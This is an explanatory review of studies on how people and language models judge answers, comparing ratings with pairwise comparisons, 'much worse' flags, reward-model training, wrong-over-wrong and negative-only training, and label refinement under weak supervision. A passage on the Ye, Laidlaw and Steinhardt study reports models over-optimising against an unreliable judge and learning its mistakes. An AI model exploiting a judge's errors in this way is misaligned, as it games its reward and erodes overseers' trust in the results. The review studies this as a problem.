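Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to rate single answers from Alpaca, a small 2023 language model, on a scale of 1 to 7 and, independently, to choose between pairs of the same answers or call them equal. The ratings and the comparisons agreed on only 41 per cent of 500 pairs. Another 45 per cent were mild disagreements, in which one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In the remaining 14 per cent, the two formats produced opposite winners. Where both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time, compared with half for a coin toss. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was about as inconsistent as the people when it judged 42,000 pairs.

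The pairs with conflicting verdicts were closer in perceived quality than the others, and annotators disagreed with one another more when comparing them. This is encouraging for flagging only much worse answers, because that would leave many of those pairs unranked.

Some of the conflict arose because annotators attended to different qualities in each format. In one case, those comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those rating each answer on its own marked the dense one down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite case, in which those rating favoured density and those comparing favoured accuracy, so annotators didn't consistently favour the same quality in either format.

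It is also hard to judge neutrally which format is better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1 per cent of the time and the rating-trained model's won 39.2 per cent, while an answer drawn at random from the 64 won 33.9 per cent. When people rated the answers instead, the rating-trained model came out ahead by less than a point.

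### When annotators say "much better"

The graded comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) show more directly what happens when the difference is large. Annotators first rated each of two answers on a five-point scale, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not call a tie, but they could reject both answers as too bad to rank.

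The annotators agreed only moderately. Their raw grades had a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and larger disagreements count for more. The figure rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept only the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs whose remaining grades were far apart or averaged out to no preference. The comparable figure for helpfulness ratings was 0.791. Some of the rise from 0.489 is automatic, because removing disagreements increases agreement.

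When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. When they called one answer much better, the ratings differed by three or four points, out of a maximum of four, in 93.4 per cent of cases. Comparing therefore adds most for pairs that ratings cannot separate, but a much-worse flag leaves those pairs unranked. For large differences, a developer could get nearly the same flags by subtracting one rating from the other. However, annotators rated the answers before comparing them and may have made their comparisons fit their ratings. The two might agree less if different people had rated and compared the answers.

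Flags may still avoid some bias from the order in which answers appear. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. Of that 5.1-point difference, 3.7 points came from pairs they graded only "slightly better". The second answers may have been better, since they also got higher ratings. But if the order influenced the annotators, it mostly affected close calls.

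### Reward models trained on ratings and on grades

Because the ratings and grades covered the same answers, Wang and colleagues could compare reward models trained on each. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. One version learned to predict the helpfulness rating. The others learned from about 6,800 graded pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss in three forms. The plain form ignores the grade. Another subtracts the grade as a margin, as Meta did for *Llama 2*. The new form multiplies the whole loss by the grade:

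loss = −m × log σ(r(w) − r(l))

Here r(w) and r(l) are the scores of the better and worse answers, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". For the same gap between the scores, a much-better pair pushes them apart three times as hard as a slightly-better pair. Unlike a margin, this weighting does not set a target distance between the scores. The table shows accuracy on the test pairs in RewardBench.

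| Training data | Starting from Llama 3.1 | Starting from the model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Comparisons, grade ignored | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Comparisons, grade as a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, grade as a weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Ratings did as well as the best use of grades, even though the test consists of comparisons. The difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to matter on a test of about 3,000 pairs. Using both kinds of data gave the best result, which suggests that each has information the other lacks. Weighting by the grade added about a point, so knowing the size of the difference helped a little. Nobody trained a reward model on the much-better pairs alone.

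The researchers also report that comparisons derived from ratings worked relatively poorly in early tests. They think people form different expectations when they rate answers one at a time. That is a reason to be cautious about studies that turn ratings into rankings.

### Left-wing or right-wing?

Arguments are harder to judge than most requests to a chatbot. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. For each of 1,000 arguments, three crowdworkers said whether it was political. They agreed poorly, scoring 0.305 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance. The researchers then chose 100 of the arguments that all three had called political and asked other people to compare 934 pairs. Some said which argument was more left-wing, and others said which was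 more right-wing. The rankings built from the two sets of answers agreed at 0.889.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that people are better at comparing items than at placing single ones. But their two figures come from different questions, one about whether an argument is political and the other about how left-wing it is, and the 100 arguments excluded every case on which people had disagreed. The 0.889 is also the agreement between two rankings, each pooled from about 2,800 verdicts, while the 0.305 is the agreement between individuals. Individuals often disagreed when comparing arguments too. All three gave the same answer for only 27.9 per cent of pairs when asked which was more left-wing, and for 22.5 per cent when asked which was more right-wing. Pooling the verdicts removed much of that noise, as Thurstone's method is designed to do.

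The study also tested 22 language models. Each model scored arguments one at a time, from 0 for the far left to 100 for the far right, and the researchers turned the scores into rankings. Individual models' agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. On the pairs where both the people and the models were most confident, several individual models did better, with the best reaching 0.86, but averages of several models did slightly worse. Confidence is only a rough guide to how far apart two arguments are.

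### Expert ratings of philosophical critiques

Cooper and colleagues tried to get reliable judgements on questions that have no agreed answers. Their dataset contains short texts defending a position, mostly in philosophy, AI safety and politics, and 951 critiques of those texts. Six experts gave 1,458 ratings, 946 of them from Emery Cooper. They marked each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, such as how central its target is and how much damage it does, and gave it an overall mark. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

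They rate arguments instead of conclusions partly because both sides of an unsettled debate often agree on which arguments are important. They point out that this is why philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments.

One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave it 0.9. Another critique points out that the second premise brings in the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave this one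 0.95, 1 and 1. Any of them would presumably flag the first critique as much worse.

Experts agreed less about critiques of middling quality. In one example, the text argued that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic mix, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Four experts scored the critique 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70 because they differed over whether the author had already taken this into account. Cooper and colleagues report that marks between about 0.2 and 0.8 were hard to justify precisely, while disagreements near the ends of the scale usually had a clear cause that discussion could uncover. This supports flags more directly than the crowdworker studies do, because it concerns expert judgements of hard questions, but it is the researchers' impression of their own discussions, not a measured result.

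They also tested how well experts agreed on 52 critiques. Four experts independently rated all of them, and two more rated some. The experts then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours and revised their ratings, after which only three large disagreements remained. On one critique, they largely agreed about its strength while holding opposite views about its conclusion, which is what the researchers hoped to find. But the raters were mostly the researchers, who concede that a different group might agree less. Agreement after hours of discussion is also weak evidence of how one expert working alone would rate critiques.

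### An error measure that counts the size of a mistake

Cooper and colleagues score a judge by how well it orders critiques of the same text. If the expert gave two critiques the marks h₁ and h₂, with h₁ higher, the judge's loss on that pair is

- 0 if the judge puts them in the same order,
- h₁ − h₂ if the judge reverses them,
- (h₁ − h₂) / 2 if the judge gives them equal marks.

The weighted ranking error averages the loss over all pairs of critiques of each text, then averages the results over the texts. Suppose the expert marks three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The much-worse flag in the last column below requires a gap of at least 0.6, so only the pair marked 0.9 and 0.1 counts.

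| Judge's order, best first | Gaps of the reversed pairs | Share of pairs reversed | Weighted ranking error | Flagged pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 1 of 1 |

Swapping the top two critiques gives a weighted error of 0.133, while putting the worst one first gives 0.4. The second mistake is therefore three times as bad as the first, whereas counting reversed pairs would make it only twice as bad. Cooper and colleagues give two reasons for the weights. Misordering two nearly equal critiques matters less, and it is less certain to be a mistake because the expert's marks are imprecise. A much-worse flag goes further by giving close pairs no weight.

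By this measure the experts were very consistent. In the agreement test, their first ratings had errors of only 0.007 to 0.024 against the group's final average. That average included each expert's own revised marks, which makes the errors somewhat smaller. In 2025 the best model on the whole dataset, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080 against Cooper's ratings. Random ordering had an error of 0.173, and a few small models did no better. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference.

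### A judge trained on the experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on these ratings in 2026. They asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning. Its rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gave each one. Training moved those probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's mark, which penalised small errors less than large ones. The judge learned from ratings of single critiques, not from comparisons, and the researchers have not yet used it to train a policy.

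Training lowered the weighted ranking error in all five splits of the data into training and test sets. On average, it closed about half the gap to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. In one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 in a run of twelve passes.

Most of the improvement came from recognising very weak critiques. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had marked 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave these an average mark of 0.72 and marked 29 per cent of them 0.9 or higher. The trained model marked none of them that high. Of 42 equally weak critiques written by people, the untrained model marked 10 per cent 0.9 or higher, and the trained model again marked none that high.

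The untrained model was better at ranking than those marks suggest. Its ranking error was about 0.11, well below the 0.173 that random ordering had scored on the 2025 dataset, although the test sets differ. A judge that marks every answer too generously can still rank them correctly, and a comparison only needs the ranking. But a developer who used this model's marks to decide which critiques were good enough would have accepted a lot of bad ones.

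The researchers checked whether the judge had merely learned to mark down critiques that read as if a model wrote them. Cooper and colleagues had warned of this because most model-written critiques in the dataset are weak, while most of the long ones that Cooper's team wrote are strong. When the researchers had the test critiques reworded, the trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one. Results were mixed when the critiques were translated into Mandarin. After three passes, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions, but after the longer run its error in Mandarin was nearly as low as in English. The judge therefore wasn't relying on exact wording, but it may have used other superficial cues that survive rewording and translation.

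### How models compare answers

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models from older families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, compare 13,952 pairs of arguments on logic, persuasiveness and contribution to resolving the dispute. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, agreed moderately with people (kappa 0.493). Only one person had judged each pair, so it isn't clear how much more closely a second person would have agreed with the first.

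The models were much more consistent than they were accurate. Across three runs, at most 7.75 per cent of their verdicts changed. The smaller models were the most stable and the least accurate, so asking one of them again would mostly reproduce its mistakes.

Reading two answers together does not necessarily make a model a better judge. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained models to read both answers and name the better one. These models reached at most 90.0 per cent on RewardBench, or 88.1 when they had to write out reasons first. Reward models that started from the same version of Llama but scored each answer separately reached 91.5 to 93.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing is harder for a model because it has to assess both answers before choosing. It is not settled that judges are weaker at comparing, because the experiments used only about 6,800 pairs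 for training and NVIDIA has since used a judge that reads two answers at once for Nemotron 3 Nano.

A model comparing two answers can also be biased by their order, which cannot happen when it marks a single answer. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 work that put this bias at between 25 and 75 per cent for early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, far more than in their human annotators. Bansal and colleagues dealt with it by asking GPT-3.5 about each pair in both orders and recording a tie whenever the verdict changed. A developer could similarly keep a much-worse flag only if the model flags the same answer in both orders.

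Judges can also learn another judge's preferences. On the hardest part of RewardBench, the best NVIDIA reward model scored within about two points of a rival from Skywork on questions where people had supplied the correct verdicts, but trailed it by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had supplied them. Skywork's training data appears to have included GPT-4's judgements, so its model may have learned to agree with GPT-4 rather than to judge better.

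There is less evidence on style. Bansal and colleagues found that the answers people and GPT-3.5 preferred in comparisons were not longer, on average, than the ones they rejected. The untrained Qwen judge, which marked critiques one at a time, gave weak model-written critiques 0.10 more on average than equally weak human ones. Style may not be the only cause, because other judge models had helped select the model-written critiques for the dataset, and some were included because those judges overrated them. None of these studies gave a model the same answers in both formats while changing only the style, so they cannot show whether style affects comparisons more than single marks.

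Suppose a judge gave fluent answers a fixed bonus of 0.10. When the judge compared a fluent answer with a plainer one, the bonus would reverse the verdict only if the fluent answer was worse by less than 0.10. If the judge flagged an answer only when it was worse by at least 0.6, the bonus could get a better, plainer answer flagged only if the judge had mistakenly rated it at least 0.5 lower than the fluent one even without the bonus. However, the bonus could prevent a fluent answer from being flagged when it should be, if the true gap was between 0.6 and 0.7.

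## Does training on much-worse judgements produce fewer wrong answers?

A judge that recognises bad answers is useful in training only if the policy then writes fewer of them. Experiments with signals similar to the much-worse flag usually find fewer bad answers after training, at least on questions with known answers, but the improvement can be small, and one careful study found almost none. None of these experiments trained a model on flags alone. There is even less evidence on hard-to-label targets, since nobody has yet trained a policy with the judge that learned from experts' ratings of philosophical critiques.

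### Training on wrong answers only

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, trained a model on wrong-over-wrong pairs, in which both answers are wrong but one is preferred as less wrong. In their main example, the task is to find the shortest route between two points in a network. The shortest route has length 5, and a model has produced routes of length 8 and 11. If both routes exist, anyone can see that 8 is better than 11 without knowing the correct length, which the training data never include.

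The researchers measured how wrong a route was with the formula

quality = 1 − |length given − true length| / (longest route − true length)

If the longest route that never visits a point twice has length 20, the answer 8 gets 0.8 and the answer 11 gets 0.6. Three other tasks each had their own measure of quality. For a puzzle with three blanks, it was the share of blanks filled correctly. For short biographies, it was the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. For multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, it was a plausibility score from another model. These measures were used to check the judges and were not shown to them.

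Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each wrote ten answers to every question. The researchers removed the correct ones and had the same three models judge the rest, either by comparing two answers or by scoring each from 0 to 5. The table shows how often GPT-4o, the best judge, picked the less wrong answer, and how often two simple rules did.

| Method | Verdicts that were right |
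|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer, widest half of the gaps in length | 48.8% |
| Prefer the answer the model gives more often, widest half of the gaps | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o compares two answers | 56.2% |
| The same, keeping only verdicts that survive a change of order | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o scores answers, widest half of the score gaps | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o scores answers, widest tenth of the score gaps | 70.9% |

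Keeping only the pairs of answers with the widest gaps in score is fairly similar to keeping only pairs where one answer is flagged as much worse. This filter gave the most accurate verdicts, but nearly three in ten were still wrong. Without any filter, GPT-4o's scores identified the less wrong answer only 39 per cent of the time, mainly because it often gave two different wrong answers the same score, and ties counted as errors.

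Judges were also more accurate when the true gap between two answers was larger. The 2024 preprint of *Varying Shades of Wrong* reports that, on the puzzles, judges were right 51.8 per cent of the time when one answer had one more correct blank than the other, 63.6 per cent when it had two more, and 69.6 per cent when it had three more. The last figure doesn't describe a choice between two wrong answers, because an answer can have three more correct blanks only if it is completely right. The largest possible gap between two wrong puzzle answers is two blanks, and judges still missed it more than a third of the time.

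GPT-4o was much worse at judging its own mistakes. When it chose between its own wrong answers, its accuracy on the tenth of pairs with the widest score gaps ranged from 40 to 59 per cent across tasks. This matters because the strongest available model often has to be both the model being trained and the judge. On harder problems about networks and chess, the same method's accuracy fell by almost a quarter. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer judges may do better on all these tasks.

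Yao and colleagues then trained the Llama model with DPO on 4,000 pairs at a time. The next table shows the results when Llama had written all the answers, averaged over the four tasks. Calibration error is the average mismatch between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Pairs used for training | Quality of the answers that are still wrong | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
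| None | 0.515 | 34.8% | 0.378 |
| Comparisons that survive a change of order | 0.569 | 38.9% | 0.285 |
| Widest half of the score gaps | 0.579 | 37.6% | 0.355 |
| Widest tenth of the score gaps | 0.605 | 40.8% | 0.369 |
| Pairs ranked by the true measures | 0.600 | 38.9% | 0.345 |

Training only on wrong answers made Llama answer correctly more often. A plausible explanation is that Llama already proposed the 5 sometimes, and learning to prefer shorter routes made it do so more often.

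Training on the pairs with the widest score gaps gave the largest gain in correct answers, larger even than training on pairs ranked by the true measures, which include many narrow differences. This is the study's most encouraging result for much-worse flags, but most of the advantage over the widest half comes from the network task, where the test set had only about 38 questions. The widest gaps did least for calibration, and on the puzzles they made it worse, raising the error from 0.235 to 0.315. Yao and colleagues suspect that a model needs practice with close distinctions to learn how confident to be, which training on much-worse flags would not provide.

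Training on correct answers still works better when a developer has them. On the three tasks where the researchers could pair a correct answer with a wrong one, these pairs raised the share of correct answers by up to 13 percentage points on average, about twice as much as the best wrong-over-wrong pairs. The network task was an exception, where 30.3 per cent of answers were correct after training on wrong-over-wrong pairs, compared with 26.8 per cent after training on pairs with a correct answer.

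The method failed on two further sets of questions, one about medicine and one about university science. Accuracy fell from 56.6 per cent to between 54.8 and 56.5 on the medical questions, and went from 10.5 per cent to between 6.8 and 10.8 on the science questions. These questions have correct answers, but no obvious measure of how wrong a mistake is. For example, one wrong drug is not clearly "closer" to the right drug than another. If judging one wrong answer better than another is only meaningful with such a measure, the method will help least with questions that lack one.

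### When both answers come from weaker models

The pairs in these experiments came partly from the model being trained. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* whether a model can learn from two answers that are both worse than its own. They hypothesised that the difference between the answers, which they call the delta, can be enough.

The first experiment used the number of bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters normally wrote 5.9 per answer.

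| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Copy answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Copy answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to copy an answer with three headings made it write fewer headings. But when it was trained to prefer three headings to two, it learned that more is better and turned almost every word into a heading. The comparison pushed the model in one direction without setting a limit, which is harmless only when more of the quality being compared is always better.

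In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had already had supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, they took answers from two smaller models of the same family and recorded the answer from the larger of the two as better, without using a judge. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions.

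| Source of the preferred and rejected answers | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu's original pairs, from much larger models and judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

Every trained model in the table improved on the starting model, even when the preferred answers came from a model more than 11 points weaker. Training on the best cheap pairs worked as well as training on the original pairs, for which the GPT-4o judgements alone cost about $10,000.

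Part of the gain may still come from imitating a better model. Qwen 3B scores 63.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems on which Tülu started at 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 doesn't show that it learned from a weaker model. Imitation is less likely to explain the gain from Llama 3B, which scored 75.7 on school mathematics to Tülu's 76.0. Training Tülu to prefer Llama 3B's answers to Llama 1B's raised Tülu's score to 81.5, reducing its share of wrong answers from 24.0 to 18.5 per cent.

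Recording the larger model's answer as better is a crude rule. GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of those verdicts, but using GPT-4o's verdicts instead gave a score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the rule. As in the experiments with wrong-over-wrong pairs, the accuracy of individual verdicts mattered less than one would expect.

The size of the gap mattered more. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's gains grew with the average gap between preferred and rejected answers up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Wide gaps were no worse than moderate ones, which is encouraging for flags. But the result also suggests that a developer who uses only pairs where one answer is *much* worse gains nothing over one who accepts a modest average difference, and would have fewer pairs to train on.

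Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter models. Both answers in these pairs were far better than Tülu's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both. Geng and colleagues think this taught the model to avoid good behaviour. Training on correct judgements can therefore make a model worse when both answers are far better than its own.

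#### Why a weak pair can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their hypothesis for a very simple model. Each question is a list of d random numbers, and the right answer depends on which side of a boundary the list falls. A model is a direction in the same space. Its accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one, and its error rate is arccos(α)/π. Training raises the probability of the stronger teacher's answers and lowers that of the weaker teacher's. It can improve the student if

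(α₁ − α₂) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

where α₁ and α₂ belong to the stronger and weaker teachers and α₀ to the student. The left side is the useful signal. The overlap measures how much more the stronger teacher shares the student's mistakes than the weaker one does.

Suppose the student has α₀ = 0.9, so it is right 85.6 per cent of the time, and the teachers have 0.5 and 0.3, so they are right 66.7 and 59.7 per cent of the time. The left side is 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.038, so the overlap must stay below 0.042. If the teachers' mistakes point in random directions, about 23 per cent of such pairs exceed that limit when d is 100, but only about 1 per cent do when d is 1,000. The share falls because two teachers are less likely to differ in the way that reinforces the student's errors when the space has more dimensions.

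Mistakes that both teachers make cancel out of the overlap, but mistakes that the student shares with only the stronger teacher remain. For example, if the student and the stronger teacher had both learned from the faulty schoolbook that Carthage conquered Rome, and the weaker teacher had never seen it, training on the pairs would strengthen the student's false belief. The proof relies on random directions, which make such coincidences rare, but real models learn from much of the same text, and their errors are not random.

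### Punishing wrong answers without rewarding right ones

A flag mainly marks an answer as bad, so it matters whether a model can learn from rejected answers alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. A program gave each attempt +1 if its final answer was correct and −1 if it was not. The researchers then trained one version of the model only on the correct attempts, to make them more likely, and another only on the incorrect attempts, to make them less likely.

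The mathematics of a single step shows how the two differ. Treat each answer to the Roman question as a single token. If the policy writes answer y, which gets a reward R, training changes the raw score behind each answer v in proportion to

R × π(y) × (1 − π(y)) if v is y itself

−R × π(y) × π(v) for every other answer

where π is the current probability. The next table gives the result of one large step, starting from the usual 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

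| | A, the armies | B, the constitution | C, Carthage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| After rewarding A | 48.9% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| After penalising C | 44.1% | 32.1% | 23.8% |

Rewarding A lowers the probabilities of B and C equally, as supervised fine-tuning on A does. Penalising C raises the probabilities of A and B, and A gains slightly more because the model already favoured it. Zhu and colleagues describe this as refining the model's existing knowledge.

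They trained two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. Their measure, Pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, a problem solved in 8 of 256 attempts scores 3 per cent at k = 1 and 41 per cent at k = 16. A high score depends on reliability when k is low and on variety when k is high.

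Penalising wrong attempts improved the 7-billion-parameter model's results at every number of attempts up to 256. With one attempt, this did about as well as the standard methods, PPO and its relative GRPO, which learn from both correct and wrong attempts, and with 256 it generally did better. Rewarding only correct attempts helped with one attempt, but beyond eight the model did worse than before training because its range of solutions had narrowed. On the main test set, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 94.0 per cent with one attempt and 98.0 with 64 after learning only from wrong attempts, compared with 93.9 and 98.2 for GRPO. Rewarding only correct attempts did not improve that model.

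These experiments test the use of negative signals, but not on targets that are hard to label. The program had the correct answer to every problem and never penalised a correct one, whereas a flag means only that one answer is much worse than another. The method also relies on the model already giving some probability to a better answer. If a model's only other account of the Republic had Hannibal living to sack Rome, penalising C would make that story more common. The Qwen models had already learned a great deal of mathematics, so most of the probability taken from a wrong step could go to better ones.

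It also matters which mistakes the model sees. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach a model substantially more than randomly chosen wrong answers do. Its own method trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then uses those answers to improve the main model further. Flags pick out gross errors, and these can include plausible answers, because a long proof with one false step can look right and still be much worse than a correct one. Such an answer would be among the most useful to flag, but also one of the hardest for a judge to notice.

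### Using comparisons to repair the labels

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) found that comparison training does not tolerate a poor judge, although the other results so far suggest that it does. The paper studied the case where both the supplied answers and the comparisons are unreliable, as they would be if people were supervising work they could barely follow.

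To simulate this, they had small models supervise larger ones on school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The small model wrote the training answers, which contained many mistakes, and a second copy of it learned to compare answers. After supervised fine-tuning on the flawed answers, the larger model was more accurate than the small one, but much less accurate than it could have been if trained on correct answers. Several rounds of DPO on the small model's comparisons then improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

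DPO did work when the researchers replaced the small judge with a perfect one that knew the answers. They found a likely cause of the failure by varying β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weaker penalty always gave better results with perfect judgements, but with unreliable ones a weak penalty led to over-optimisation, as the model learned the judge's mistakes. A strong penalty prevented that but kept the model too close to its starting point, which had absorbed the errors in the supplied answers.

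Ye and colleagues propose using the same comparisons to correct the training answers instead. Their procedure, iterative label refinement, repeats these steps:

1. Split the training answers into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot simply repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Show the judge the existing answer and the new one, and replace the existing answer if the judge prefers the new one.
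4. Limit the replacements to 15 per cent of the answers in each round, choosing those of which the judge is most confident.
5. Train a new model from the beginning on the revised answers.

Suppose a hurried historian wrongly answered the Roman question with C, the Carthaginian conquest. A model trained on the other half of the data proposes A, the judge prefers it, and the next model learns from A instead. If the judge fails to prefer A, C stays in the data for another round, but the trained model doesn't move any further towards the judge's mistaken preferences.

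The judge can reduce wrong answers without being very accurate. If exactly one answer is correct in each of 100 pairs, and the existing answer is correct in 50 of them, a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time raises the number of correct answers in the data from 50 to 70. Ye and colleagues argue that being right more than half the time is enough, which holds as long as the new answers are correct at least as often as the existing ones. If the existing answer were correct in 80 of the pairs, the same judge would reduce the number of correct answers to 70.

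Label refinement did better than DPO in all four settings with small-model supervisors, and on mathematics its advantage was larger when the model being trained was larger. The judge's comparisons were essential, since performance got worse when the researchers replaced answers without asking the judge.

The procedure was also tested with human workers, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was trained on the results over two rounds. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker replaced this with a model's correct explanation. A much-worse flag should catch this kind of case. Label refinement again improved the model more than DPO did. With DPO, the model improved slowly under a strong penalty and quickly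 reached a plateau under a weak one.

The results from hurried people most resembled the simulations with poor supplied answers but good comparisons. Ye and colleagues conclude that these answers were fairly easy to compare even under time pressure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who lack the knowledge to judge, however much time they have. The researchers also tested only DPO, and PPO with a separate reward model might work better.

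A much-worse flag would fit this procedure well, although nobody has tried it. The judge would replace an existing answer only if it was much worse than the new one. Pairs within the threshold would stay as they were, so the developer would not have to decide whether an unranked pair is a tie. The limit on replacements already has a similar effect because it favours confident verdicts.

### Why the results clash

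DPO improved models despite many wrong verdicts in experiments by Yao and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues, but not in those by Ye and colleagues. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this, but none of them tested these differences one at a time.

The starting models differed. Tülu had already had good supervised training, so a small change in roughly the right direction could help. Yao and colleagues did not first train their Llama model on flawed answers, but Ye and colleagues did. Ye's models had therefore just learned to imitate a weaker model's mistakes. Undoing that required large changes, and these required a better judge.

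The source of the pairs also differed. Geng and colleagues used a fixed collection that paired answers from models of different sizes, which built in an average quality gap. Ye and colleagues generated both answers with the policy and collected new pairs in every round. Two answers from the same policy are often close in quality, and a weak judge is least accurate on close pairs. Collecting new answers each round can also move the policy towards whatever the judge wrongly rates higher, which a fixed collection allows only to a limited extent.

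The kind of error probably matters as well. When a smaller model writes the better answer, the resulting mistake may depend on the prompt, and such mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs. Ye and colleagues expect a weak supervisor's errors to be systematic, for example because it reasons badly in the same way each time. Methods that weaken the effect of close or doubtful pairs, such as Margin Matching Preference Optimization, would help more with prompt-specific errors than with systematic ones.

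Training settings affect the results in all of this work, and the researchers often used known answers to choose them. Yao and colleagues tried several learning rates and training lengths and chose among them using questions with known answers. When they replaced DPO with four similar methods without further tuning, two made the model worse than before training, one collapsed in four of six runs and the other collapsed in all six. Ye and colleagues found that, with unreliable comparisons, DPO improved the model only within a narrow range of β.

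A developer working on a question like why the Republic fell has no marked questions to tune on, so they can't easily find that range. Label refinement removes the need to choose β, but someone still has to decide how many answers to replace and how many rounds to run. In the study with people, workers chose fewer of the model's answers in the later round. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model may not have produced consistently better answers, or that its answers may have become too complex for the workers to assess. Without known answers, a developer would find it hard to tell which had happened.

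## What happens when the judge cannot see the mistake?

People who can no longer follow a model's answers can still prefer one to another, and a developer who collects enough of their verdicts will get a clear winner. That winner may be the wrong one, depending on the kind of error the judges make. Suppose several historians vote on whether answer A, which is about the armies, is better than answer C, which says Carthage won. If each has an independent 70 per cent chance of choosing A, the majority verdict becomes more reliable as historians are added. But if most of them learned from a faulty schoolbook that Carthage won, they may each have only a 30 per cent chance of choosing A, and with enough historians the majority will almost certainly choose C.

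| Number of judges | Chance of a correct majority if each is right 70% of the time | Chance of a correct majority if each is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% |

Averaging marks has the same limit. If judges' marks vary randomly with a standard deviation of s points, and every judge also gives confident prose b points too many, the typical error in the average of n marks is

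√(b² + s² / n)

If a judge's marks have a random error of 5 points and a constant bias of 2, the typical total error is 5.4 points for one mark and 2.2 for the average of 25. Averaging a million marks would still leave an error of about 2 points, because averaging reduces only the random error.

### One hundred answers

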